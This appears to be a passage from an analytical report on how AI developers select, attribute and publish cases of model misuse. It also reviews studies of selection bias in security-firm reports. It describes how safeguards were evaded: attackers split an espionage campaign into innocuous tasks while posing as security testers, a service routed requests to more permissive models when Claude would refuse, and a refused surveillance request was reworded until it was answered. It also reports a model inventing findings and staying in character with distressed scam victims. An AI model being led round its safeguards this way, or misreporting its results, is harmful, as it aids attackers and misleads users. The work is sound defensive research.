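Developers do not require a named culprit before they publish. Of the 69 cases in the attribution columns, 48 are not linked to any named organisation or known group. Seven of the other 21 are distillation cases, in which Anthropic accuses specific companies of copying its models.

Naming a country comes closer to being a requirement. The developer names at least a country in 54 of the 69 cases, often with a warning about how confident it is. Five of the 15 exceptions are the biology cases, where Anthropic chose to withhold the countries. The other ten all involve hacking, malware or fraud, so every influence, surveillance and weapons case comes with at least a country.

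One explanation is that attribution helps to prove that an influence operation exists. A batch of political posts may look like ordinary campaigning until investigators learn that the supposed local citizens are foreign contractors, whereas a stolen database is harmful whoever took it. Another explanation is that developers detect influence operations they cannot attribute and leave them out of their reports. Both explanations predict the same published cases, so the table cannot distinguish between them. It can only rule out the strict claim that a developer never publishes a case without attribution.

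OpenAI's October 2025 report contains a counterexample to that claim. Investigators found a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with activity described by the security company Trellix. The language, working hours and themes were consistent with what the security industry knows about North Korean hackers. OpenAI published the case even though it said it could not independently make an attribution. Another developer might have waited to publish, or named North Korea on the same evidence.

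When developers do name someone, they often build on earlier work by outsiders. At least five of the 14 named cases outside distillation draw on or match public reporting about the same group. In one, a ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages for a group that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. In another, Anthropic linked an account to the surveillance company S2T, whose brochure the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Outside reporting makes the individual attributions more credible, but it also makes operators with a public history easier to name than newcomers.

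State links are common among the attributed cases, while most of the ten unattributed hacking and fraud cases look like the work of criminals. Counting only cases with a country or a name would therefore overstate states' share of the total.

### Clearance for release

After an investigation, the developer can publish the case, shorten it or keep it private. The biology chapter in Anthropic's September report gives the fullest reasons for withholding details. Anthropic left out the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying the people or their laboratories could put them at risk. Anthropic says it also withheld the specific biological agents and techniques, but the chapter names the virus or virus family in three of the five cases.

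Elsewhere, the companies give brief reasons for withholding details, or none. Anthropic gave Apple and Google some technical details of a network of deceptive dating apps privately, and published only the traces it judged useful to others. It refers to hacked organisations as "an airline" or "an energy company" without saying why. In August 2025 it covered up part of a screenshot for privacy and used simulated prompts in place of real ones. OpenAI blacked out parts of the scammers' documents in February 2026. Anthropic's two reports and OpenAI's reports of October 2025 and June 2026 do not mention a live investigation as a reason for withholding anything.

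These decisions all concern details within published cases, so they remove little from the count, but they affect how far outsiders can check it. Readers can look up the websites in many of the influence cases. The biology cases, which perhaps have the gravest implications, are among the hardest to verify because readers have no laboratory, country or precise technique to check.

Developers leave fewer traces when they omit whole cases. The 35 research efforts in Anthropic's 30-day search are not a valid denominator for its five biology cases, because most of the 35 were harmless and Anthropic does not say how many of the five came from that search. It chose the five to illustrate the kinds of requests it receives and the difficulty of judging them. That explains why they range from clerical help on avian influenza to a grant application on orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox)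 that Claude drafted in about an hour.

Selecting "notable and novel" cases should tilt the reports towards large, unusual or politically important operations. The only scam among the September report's 44 cases used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, yet Anthropic says the operation used no novel techniques of misuse. Anthropic also included the Kenyan operation, which it rated Category One, the lowest grade for reach. The company seems to interpret its rule loosely enough to include a familiar scam on a larger scale or a failed campaign in a country it had not covered. This makes the report more varied, but the tilt is harder to correct for because readers cannot tell which quality got each case included.

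### Why OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions

In October 2025, OpenAI reported no evidence of new tactics in its hacking cases or of its models giving attackers novel offensive capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic said that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Taken on their own, the two statements could suggest that AI had transformed hacking in the eleven months between them.

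Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic also says that none of its operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that attackers still relied on stolen passwords, unpatched systems and phishing. In its view, the amount of skilled labour that an attack needs has changed. OpenAI instead asked whether its models offered anything that attackers could not have found in public sources. A model might offer nothing of that kind and still allow one person to do the work of five. OpenAI noticed smaller gains of the same sort, including faster routine coding and fewer language errors.

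The companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its model's output with all the information already available to an attacker, however long it would take to find and use. Anthropic compares the finished operation with the number of skilled people it would once have required. Anthropic's comparison will nearly always show more uplift, and it relies more on the investigators' judgement.

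The difference in dates explains little, because Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion before OpenAI's report appeared. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that people with few technical skills were using AI to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Its leading case was a criminal who, with Claude's help, may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month. OpenAI's 2026 reports do not show whether it would still say the same about hackers, because the February report has no chapter on hacking and the June report covers only influence operations.

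The products matter more, because they affect how much of an operation each company can see. The criminal in the August case used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that can run commands as well as write them, so Anthropic could watch parts of an intrusion as it happened. In OpenAI's three hacking cases, the users asked ChatGPT for code, advice or phishing messages, mostly to use elsewhere. In the Russian-language case, OpenAI said that its models had not run any of the attacker's tools and that it could not verify activity outside its platform. If the attacker had assembled harmless-looking fragments into something new, OpenAI might have had no evidence of it.

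It is hard to say how much detection contributed. Anthropic found the August extortion case, and a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese organisations, through one-off searches by its investigators. Such searches may lead to more striking cases than routine alerts, but OpenAI does not say how it found its three. Three is also a very small sample. If a fifth of all hacking operations showed a novel capability, three chosen at random would include none about half the time (0.8³, or 51%).

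Case choice affects Anthropic's conclusion more than OpenAI's, but its effect depends on how one reads "no longer require". Taken literally, the phrase means that something is possible, so one sound case of an unskilled person carrying out a sophisticated attack would prove it. Anthropic also claims more broadly that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals, and that a way of working the company first reported in a suspected state campaign in November 2025 has spread to every class of actor it investigated. Notable cases cannot show how often unskilled attackers succeed, because failed attempts are seldom notable.

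Even the literal claim needs good evidence that the attackers lacked skill, and several of the September cases offer evidence that they were skilled. One involved a suspected Russian state group, and another involved computing students in China, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic itself calls some suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, "advanced threat actors".

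The French-speaking hacktivist fits the claim better. This person, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations, but Anthropic says little about what they could do without Claude. The evidence is stronger for a ransomware seller in Britain whom Anthropic described in 2025. Anthropic inferred from the seller's conversations with Claude that they could not write encryption code or solve technical problems without help, yet they were selling working malware for $400 to $1,200. The conversations are reasonable evidence, although a competent programmer who delegates everything to an AI may leave similar records.

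The contrast between the companies probably comes mostly from their different comparisons and from what their products let them observe. Anthropic's preference for sophisticated cases widens it. The eleven months between the two statements may also have mattered, but these reports provide no way to measure how much.

### Whether the cases reflect all frontier models

In an August 2025 report, Anthropic said its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models from any developer. The report contains almost no data from other developers, so the claim was an educated guess.

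OpenAI's report two months later partly supports it. Scammers were using ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and malware developers were asking it for code, much as Anthropic had found with Claude. Some of the actors were the same. OpenAI linked the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025. The later Kenyan case also began when OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban.

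Actors who use several models often give them different jobs. The romance-scam chatbot in Anthropic's August report advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", for emotionally intelligent replies, and used other models to make images. The dating-app network of 2026 divided its work similarly. Claude played the invented women and men, a smaller model from another developer suggested short replies for human workers to send, and a third model edited pictures. Each developer would have seen only part of the scam.

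Refusals also make one developer's cases differ from another's. In one of the September biology cases, the operators of a service for researchers built a system that sent requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, and ran a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. The stricter developer then sees the milder requests but not the ones it would most like to know about. Anthropic's cases are therefore a better guide to the kinds of people who misuse AI than to what those people ask other companies' models to do.

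### No hacking found on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic also says in its September report that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in its cyber investigations. These are its most capable classes of model, above the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that appear in the report's hacking cases. In the introduction, Anthropic makes the slightly different claim that none of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. A developer could truthfully say this about its published cases even if it had found others involving these models and left them out, so the statement about the cyber investigations is stronger.

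Anthropic credits its safeguards, which greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The exception, which appears to be the Chinese company Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gives this explanation some support. According to Anthropic, the safeguards made Zhipu's results worse and it eventually gave up. Its employees then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because they judged their protections to be weaker. In a similar case in biology, classifiers on stronger models confined a researcher's work on avian influenza to two of Anthropic's weakest models.

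These cases suggest that strong safeguards can drive people away from a model. They also show where those people go next, so the clean record on Fable may be connected to some of the misuse on Opus. Anthropic's total misuse could stay the same while one model's record improved. In September 2026 the company was still offering the older models alongside the new ones.

Fewer opportunities for misuse could also have produced the same result. The general public cannot use Mythos, and Fable came out partway through the period the report covers. Hackers were interested in models they could not reach. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. Anthropic published six hacking cases involving its other models. If Fable and Mythos together had received a tenth as much use as those models, and people had misused them at the same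 rate, the expected number of published cases would be 0.6 and the chance of seeing none would be about 55%.

Some misuse may also have gone undetected, since the people best able to get past strong safeguards may be the best at avoiding notice too. The September report does not give usage figures for Fable and Mythos or the share of test attacks on them that Anthropic's monitoring caught. It does suggest that obvious hacking on those models was rare or absent during their first months, at least among users whose conversations Anthropic could inspect.

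## The dispute over publicity as a motive for publishing

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published a report about a single espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Within days, several security researchers dismissed the report as marketing. A developer that publishes to attract attention would probably choose different cases from one that publishes to warn people, so the charge affects what readers can infer from threat reports in general.

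### What Anthropic claimed about GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

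The hackers had built a software framework around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target. The framework then divided the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

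Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pattern and pace of activity, which peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for someone typing requests. Humans approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

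Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The hackers relied mostly on open-source tools, and their own programming connected those tools to Claude.

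In an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. He also estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. It is unclear whether the 80 to 90% figure accounts for the building work. Anthropic applies the figure to "tactical work", but it also puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which would be too low if the total included a lot of human programming.

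### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He added that the hackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" that existing products could detect, so defenders had nothing to act on. In another post, which Digitpatrox quotes, he inferred that Anthropic had left out the indicators because it did not want people to point out that existing defences would probably have been enough.

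The Stack, a technology news site, collected similar complaints. A security specialist who uses the name djnn said that threat reports normally include the attackers' domain names, file fingerprints, phishing addresses and tools, and that Anthropic's included none of these. Another consultant described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one from October 2025 in which the security firm Volexity published indicators for a group that it believed was using AI.

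Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. CyberScoop does not quote anyone who received the indicators.

Even if Klein's reply is true, it answers only part of the complaint. Indicators help defenders find an intruder, and they also let outsiders check a developer's account. Private sharing can help organisations that have an agreement with Anthropic find intruders, but everyone else has to take the account on trust. If existing products already detect the hackers' tools, however, publishing indicators would have helped defenders less than Beaumont implies, although it would still have helped outsiders check the account.

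By September 2026, Anthropic had changed its practice. Its report that month included indicators for five of the six hacking cases, all except that of a group of Chinese-speaking hackers probably based in Changsha. For the French-speaking hacktivist, Anthropic listed internet addresses and domains. For the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, it also listed Telegram groups and the places where they had sent stolen data. It referred back to the GTG-1002 campaign but still gave no indicators for it.

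Anthropic does not explain the change. It may have listened to its critics, or found it easier to expose criminals than a state's spies, though one of the five cases involves suspected Russian intelligence hackers. The indicators were also fairly old when they were published. In the dating-app scam, a network address published in September had been observed in April. Attackers can replace such addresses quickly, so the lists are probably more useful for checking past break-ins than for blocking new ones.

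### Missing detail and doubts about autonomy

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted to know much more. According to CyberScoop, she asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated and how often humans had intervened. Anthropic had said at which points humans gave approval, but not how often they rejected Claude's work or how many of its findings were false. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot estimate how much AI helped the attackers. Easterly also asked for the prompts. Publishing them might have helped other hackers get past Claude's safeguards, though Anthropic did not give that as its reason for leaving them out.

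Daniel Card, another cybersecurity researcher, called the report "marketing guff". He accepted that AI was a "super boost" but objected to treating it like Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. Anthropic had encouraged this reaction by calling the campaign a "fundamental shift" in how advanced hackers use AI and by claiming several firsts. But it also described the AI's invented findings and the human approvals, and these details are closer to Card's view than the headline claims are.

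Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, had a more basic doubt. Quoted in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, he asked why models would give attackers 90% of what they wanted when other users had to put up with obstruction and hallucinations. Tentler seems to have misread the figure. Anthropic meant that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, not that it succeeded that often. A tool could do nearly all the work on 30 targets, produce a lot of nonsense and still get into a few of them.

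Critics also had an earlier reason to suspect exaggeration. In 2024, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". According to The Stack, a security researcher pointed out that Opus had apparently invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. This is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's claims about what its models can do, but it is only one incident.

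### What Anthropic gains and risks by publishing

In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, an article in the news outlet Semafor, Jones (2025) argued that frightening disclosures benefit the company. If Chinese hackers choose Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, that suggests Claude is better. The disclosures also present Anthropic as the industry's "playground safety captain" and show regulators that it reports its own problems. Jones observed that none of the disclosures had ruined Anthropic's reputation and that they had strengthened its standing as an open company.

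The November report also contains something close to a sales argument. Anthropic asks why it should keep releasing models that hackers can misuse, and answers that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. It says its own investigators used Claude extensively on the case. It also urges security teams to try AI in their work, which may be sound advice but comes from a company that sells AI.

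Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The GTG-1002 case gives this theory little support, because the hackers used a closed model and Anthropic asked for better safeguards and more sharing of threat information across the industry. Meta had its own interest in the matter, since it had released open-weight models.

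Admitting misuse can also harm a company. Jones cites research by academics in Texas suggesting that scandals damage a company's image and make people less likely to buy from it. Australian academics found that repeated or vague disclosures can make customers suspicious, and Jones notes that some readers attacked the November report as vague. A company that wanted only to impress security experts would have done better to include the indicators. But experts may not have been the main audience, and a dramatic summary could still impress politicians, investors and the public.

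*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the advisory firm Forrester, takes a middle position. It calls such reports "marketing" intended to win the trust of businesses that hesitate to adopt AI. Forrester still values them, because only the developers can see the activity they describe, and each company that publishes puts pressure on the others. It also thinks critics should not expect an AI developer to write like a leading security vendor. That is a better excuse for an unusual format than for leaving out evidence that Anthropic had.

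Public warnings can reach people whom private sharing misses. In September 2026, Anthropic described how a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model. Any business that has an API key can learn from the case, including the many that have no information-sharing agreement with Anthropic.

### What each motive predicts

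Developers' statements do not settle whether they publish for publicity. Anthropic said that it published the GTG-1002 case to help others strengthen their defences, and it had given the same reason in almost the same words in August (Anthropic, 2025). A company seeking publicity would probably say this too, so companies' choices are better evidence of their motives.

| Choice | A developer that mainly wants attention | A developer that mainly wants to protect people |
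|---|---|---|
| Cases | Prefers dramatic cases, and ones that flatter its models, embarrass rivals or support its politics | Prefers cases that others can act on, including dull scams and cases that upset customers or allies |
| Timing | Publishes near product launches, share sales or political debates | Publishes as soon as the investigation and warnings to victims allow |
| Detail | Tells a vivid story with little that outsiders can check | Gives indicators, methods and uncertainties |
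| Its own failures | Omits them, or includes only those it has already fixed | Includes them whenever others could learn from them |

An observation helps to distinguish the motives only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose a reader starts undecided and thinks that, after uncovering a dramatic espionage campaign, an attention-seeking developer would publish it 90% of the time and a protective one 80%. Seeing the report should raise the reader's probability of an attention motive only from 50% to 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). If the attention-seeking developer would publish an unsolved failure 20% of the time and the protective one 60%, seeing such a failure in print should lower the probability from 50% to 25%. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why the choice to publish GTG-1002 is weak evidence for either motive. Real developers may also have both motives.

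### Cases that serve a developer's interests

Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors in all seven of its distillation cases. By its count, Alibaba's campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. These accusations make rivals look like copyists and Claude look good enough to pass off as a competitor's product. Anthropic adds that its safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from Claude. That argument supports tighter restrictions on Chinese developers, including some that release open-weight models, so it comes closer to what LeCun alleged than anything in the GTG-1002 report does.

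The distillation cases are also of public interest. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded included working passwords, internal company documents and surveillance footage, and Anthropic believes the customers did not know where their data was going. It also admits that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning succeeded. A developer that cared only about protecting people could well have published these cases, though it might have put less emphasis on distillation, which mainly harms the developer.

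OpenAI's June 2026 report raises a similar question. AI companies need data centres, and one of the two operations in the report spread claims that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting a legitimate debate and existing public concerns. It rated the activity Category One, the lowest grade, and said the case mattered because it showed Chinese operators testing arguments against American AI infrastructure. People may still now associate local opposition to a data centre with Chinese propaganda.

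Low reach alone does not prove that OpenAI was serving its own interests, since Anthropic also published a Category One case from Kenya in which it had no obvious stake. OpenAI's handling of the false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked is stronger evidence. OpenAI found no sign that the accounts making those claims had posted text from its models. It included them because they interacted with accounts that had posted such text, and it devoted much of its assessment of the operation's impact to the attempt to harm its own reputation. Readers could more easily judge whether this was favouritism if OpenAI disclosed how many equally small operations on other subjects it had left out.

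Some published cases offer the developer little commercial benefit. Anthropic linked one influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, whose wealthy government any AI company might want as a customer. The operator had ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Another case involved one person who made fake political news for villagers in Bangladesh. A developer that published only flattering or useful cases would have had little reason to include either.

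### Timing

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, spent ten days working out its extent and published its report about seven weeks after that. It could plausibly have needed those seven weeks to notify victims, check the evidence and write the report, but it could also have spent some of the time preparing publicity.

The timing of the next report looks more suspicious. According to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, the report came out two days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced he was resigning over the dangers of AI, and while the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Anthropic could hardly have written up 44 cases in two days, but it could have chosen the release date. The planned share sale is harder to rule out as an influence because the company had known about it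 for longer.

The report covers accounts that Anthropic had stopped as early as December 2025, so it may have published some cases about nine months later. Prompt public warnings would have been more consistent with a desire to protect people, but Anthropic says it had already shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Readers would have less reason to suspect developers of timing reports to suit the news if developers published on a fixed schedule announced in advance. OpenAI came close to this by publishing collections every four months, but stopped doing so after February 2026.

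### Embarrassing failures

The September report includes several failures that a publicist would probably have wanted to leave out. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on potential troublemakers, but it answered a reworded request with guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". In a related case, it helped over many sessions without intervention. The dating-app scammers got Claude to stay in character even with users who disclosed serious illness or distress, and in a few sampled exchanges Claude had identified the harm in its written reasoning.

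Anthropic sometimes reports failures that it has not resolved. It banned the operators of a service that gave virologists hidden access to Claude, but they returned within days, and Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the case.

Even so, these admissions do not rule out self-interest. Anthropic uses the biology cases to argue that developers need to verify users' identities, retain some data and limit their most powerful biology tools to trusted users, all of which it already favoured. A stronger test would be whether the company disclosed a serious failure involving its newest model shortly before a launch or share sale, especially one that did not support any of its proposals. Readers could not learn anything from the absence of such a disclosure unless they knew that such a failure had occurred.

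An outside reviewer with access to unpublished cases could test the motives more directly by comparing published and unpublished cases that were about equally useful to defenders. If the published ones more often involved Chinese rivals or critics of data centres, self-interest would be the more likely explanation.

### The incentive to reassure

A company that wants customers and investors also has a reason to publish cases that reassure them. Forrester thinks vendors design these reports to show that they detected the activity, intervened, stopped it and added protections. This incentive would favour publishing cases that the developer stopped early, that did little damage or that involved older models. Anthropic's statement that only one misuse case, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos is good news for a company about to sell shares. The Associated Press repeated the statement.

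A wish to reassure readers cannot explain every published case either. Before Anthropic stopped them, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. GTG-1002 had broken into several targets before Anthropic banned its accounts. Claude Opus 5, a recent model, wrote the orthopoxvirus grant application.

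A developer can both alarm and reassure readers by presenting attackers as highly capable and its own response as effective. Cases chosen to convey both messages would over-represent skilled operators and operations that the developer stopped before they did much harm. A reader could then overestimate the attackers' skill and underestimate the damage that undetected operations cause.

### Motive, truth and representativeness

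Even if Anthropic published the GTG-1002 report entirely for publicity, its account could still be accurate. The relevant evidence is in Anthropic's logs, the attackers' infrastructure and the victims' systems, most of which the public cannot see. Two outside examples make the account plausible by showing that such a campaign was feasible, but they don't show that this one happened as Anthropic described. According to CyberScoop, New York University researchers had already built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. heise mentions Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools.

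The attribution to China rests on evidence that is only partly public. Klein cited technical and behavioural overlaps with earlier Chinese state hackers, as well as targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, but said he could not disclose everything. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that China's Foreign Ministry denied supporting hacking. Office hours and holidays can suggest where people work but not who employs them, so the case for state sponsorship depends mostly on evidence that outsiders have not seen.

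GTG-1002 may have wanted publicity too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers could have used a private model, and that choosing a closely monitored American one suggested they wanted to be seen. If so, developers would be more likely to catch operations that sought attention, which would be another selection effect. But many of the Chinese users in Anthropic's September report disguised their locations or went through resellers to reach Claude. A simpler explanation is that GTG-1002 thought Claude was the best tool and hoped to escape notice.

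A developer's motive for publishing doesn't show whether its published cases are representative. In the invented example with 39 published cases, advanced operations made up 2.6% of those the developer detected but 51% of those it published. That distortion would be the same whether the developer chose the advanced cases to impress investors or to warn hospitals. Even a developer with no interest in publicity would have good reason to publish new and dangerous methods first.

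The developer's motive matters more when readers draw conclusions from what its reports leave out. A developer that wanted to protect people would have a reason to disclose that it had found hackers misusing its best model. Silence from a developer worried about its share price would be weaker evidence that no such misuse had occurred, because that developer would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

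## Studies of selection in commercial cybersecurity reports

Security firms published threat reports long before AI developers did. Many began after 2009, when the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed a Chinese espionage campaign against government agencies and civil society groups in 103 countries. Researchers now have enough of these reports to compare them in bulk and look for kinds of attack that seem to be missing.

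Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, looked for neglected victims. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, studied how long attacks take to become public. Their results suggest that security firms write little about ordinary attacks on people of no commercial interest, and that the most secretive state espionage may take years to become public, if it ever does.

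### Victims of no commercial interest

Security firms sell protection and private reports but give their public reports away. Customers find it hard to measure how well a firm would defend them, and Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that a public report on a spectacular break-in therefore advertises the firm's skill. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky, had already written in 2015 that firms used the reports to seek a "PR-coup" that would attract customers and earn the industry's respect.

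The study proposes that firms choose cases by three criteria: an unusual technique, a high-profile victim and a high-profile attacker. The evidence for these criteria came from public statements, earlier research and one interview with a threat researcher at a prominent firm, who said a case had to be "something unique, something that hasn't been reported before". In commercial terms, a high-profile victim resembles a paying customer. A high-profile attacker is already in the news or works for a government Americans regard as an adversary. Attacks on civil society, including activists, journalists and charities, tend to do badly on at least two of these criteria, because the victims have little money and attackers can get past their weak defences with cheap, familiar methods.

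Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. Of the commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. It was the main focus of only 22 (4% of all commercial reports), while 30 gave it secondary attention and 30 mentioned it in passing. Eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments, against particular targets. Yet the Citizen Lab had found infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries by 2018, up from 12 in 2012.

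The commercial and independent reports also pointed to different attackers and different parts of the world.

| Attacks on civil society | Commercial reports | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns attributed to a state | 40 | 17 |
| Attributed to China, Russia or Iran | 35 (88%) | 6 (35%) |
| Attributed to other states | Vietnam 3, North Korea 1, Lebanon 1 | Ethiopia 3, Mexico 3, and one each for Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain |
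| Cases in Africa | 3, all in Egypt | 12, in five countries |

The commercial reports had no cases from South America. Maschmeyer and colleagues also used records from a helpline that Access Now, a digital rights group, runs for people who think someone has attacked them. These requests came from a wider range of countries than the cases in the commercial reports, although the sample was short. (The paper gives its length both as 17 months and as January 2016 to May 2018.)

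The 13% alone does little to show that the reports underrepresent civil society, because nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks hit civil society, and it could also be 13%. Maschmeyer told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that nobody can say how much is missing, because there is no more objective dataset to compare the reports with.

The independent reports can't fill that role because, as the study acknowledges, research centres such as the Citizen Lab look for attacks on civil society. Deibert also directs the Citizen Lab. Their reports do establish that seven governments carried out at least 11 campaigns of a kind that firms could have covered, and none of those governments appears among the attackers in the commercial reports' civil society cases. This is good evidence of omission but weaker evidence about the 88%, because China, Russia and Iran may really be responsible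 for most such attacks, as Maschmeyer and colleagues accept is conceivable.

They call their counts a hoop test. The theory would have failed if firms had written mostly about civil society, but passing the test doesn't rule out other explanations. The most obvious alternative is that firms never saw the attacks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, large security firms analyse data from their clients' computers and networks. They may not see attacks on a charity that isn't a client, so its absence from their reports could be as much because firms are unlikely to detect such attacks as because they are unlikely to publish them.

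### Three campaigns in detail

The case studies help separate what firms didn't see from what they didn't publish. One concerned APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. The Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns belonged to civil society, close to the 24% in governments. The security firm SecureWorks put the civil society share at 36% in a similar campaign in 2016. Firms therefore had the information, and an early commercial report had highlighted APT28's interest in journalists. But only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society, and just two made it a priority.

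This is stronger evidence than the overall count because it has a benchmark for the same attacker. The benchmark is imperfect because a share of targets is not the same as a share of reports. If APT28 attacked activists in separate campaigns, many reports on its other campaigns would have had no activists to mention, but if it usually targeted them alongside officials and soldiers, as it did in these two campaigns, nearly every report could have mentioned them.

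Another case involved Tropic Trooper, a group with suspected links to China that attacked Tibetan activists as well as governments and companies in Asia. Five commercial reports covered the group without mentioning civil society. One of them, by Trend Micro, listed a domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the indicators of compromise but did not discuss it. Another cited the Citizen Lab's research on the group. Maschmeyer and colleagues do not consider this evidence conclusive, but it suggests that companies detected at least some of the attacks on civil society and left them out of their reports.

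The last campaign used basic phishing against Tibetan activists, and the Citizen Lab estimated that it cost its operators about $1,000. No security firm reported it. Six months after the Citizen Lab published its report, Recorded Future published research on a later campaign that it attributed to the same attacker, who had become more sophisticated by then. This fits the theory, but it could also have happened because Recorded Future read the Citizen Lab's report and started looking.

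All three campaigns came from Citizen Lab reports, so they cannot show whether firms similarly neglect other victims, but the commercial logic would apply to any victim with little money. Cybersecurity Dive argues that small and medium-sized businesses suffer most from the gap. Lenny Zeltser, security chief at Axonius, told the publication that mundane subjects probably attract less attention than state-sponsored attacks.

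### Attacks that are slow to surface

Scholars can study an attack only after it has been discovered and made public. Oppenheimer argues that the attacks still missing from the record probably resemble the known attacks that took longest to become public. He built on existing datasets of attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. He added the date of each attack, the date the media first reported it, and information about the attackers and their techniques.

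He then fitted survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, with disclosure in place of death. The models estimate how likely an attack is to become public at each point in time, given that it has stayed secret until then, and how this likelihood varies with the type of attack.

Oppenheimer found that the delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on what the attack did. Attacks on confidentiality steal information, attacks on integrity alter it, and attacks on availability cut people off from it, for example by knocking a website offline. He concludes that missing attacks are least likely to be the work of non-state actors or to target availability, which leaves mainly state operations that steal information or quietly alter it. This pattern makes sense because outages are easy to notice and some attackers claim credit for them, while spies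 try to avoid detection.

An invented example shows how differences in disclosure delay distort the record. Suppose that 1,000 disruptive attacks and 1,000 acts of espionage begin on the same day. Each month, an attack that is still secret has a 30% chance of becoming public if it is disruptive and a 3% chance if it is espionage.

| | Disruptive | Espionage | Espionage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
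| Public after one year | 986 | 306 | 24% |
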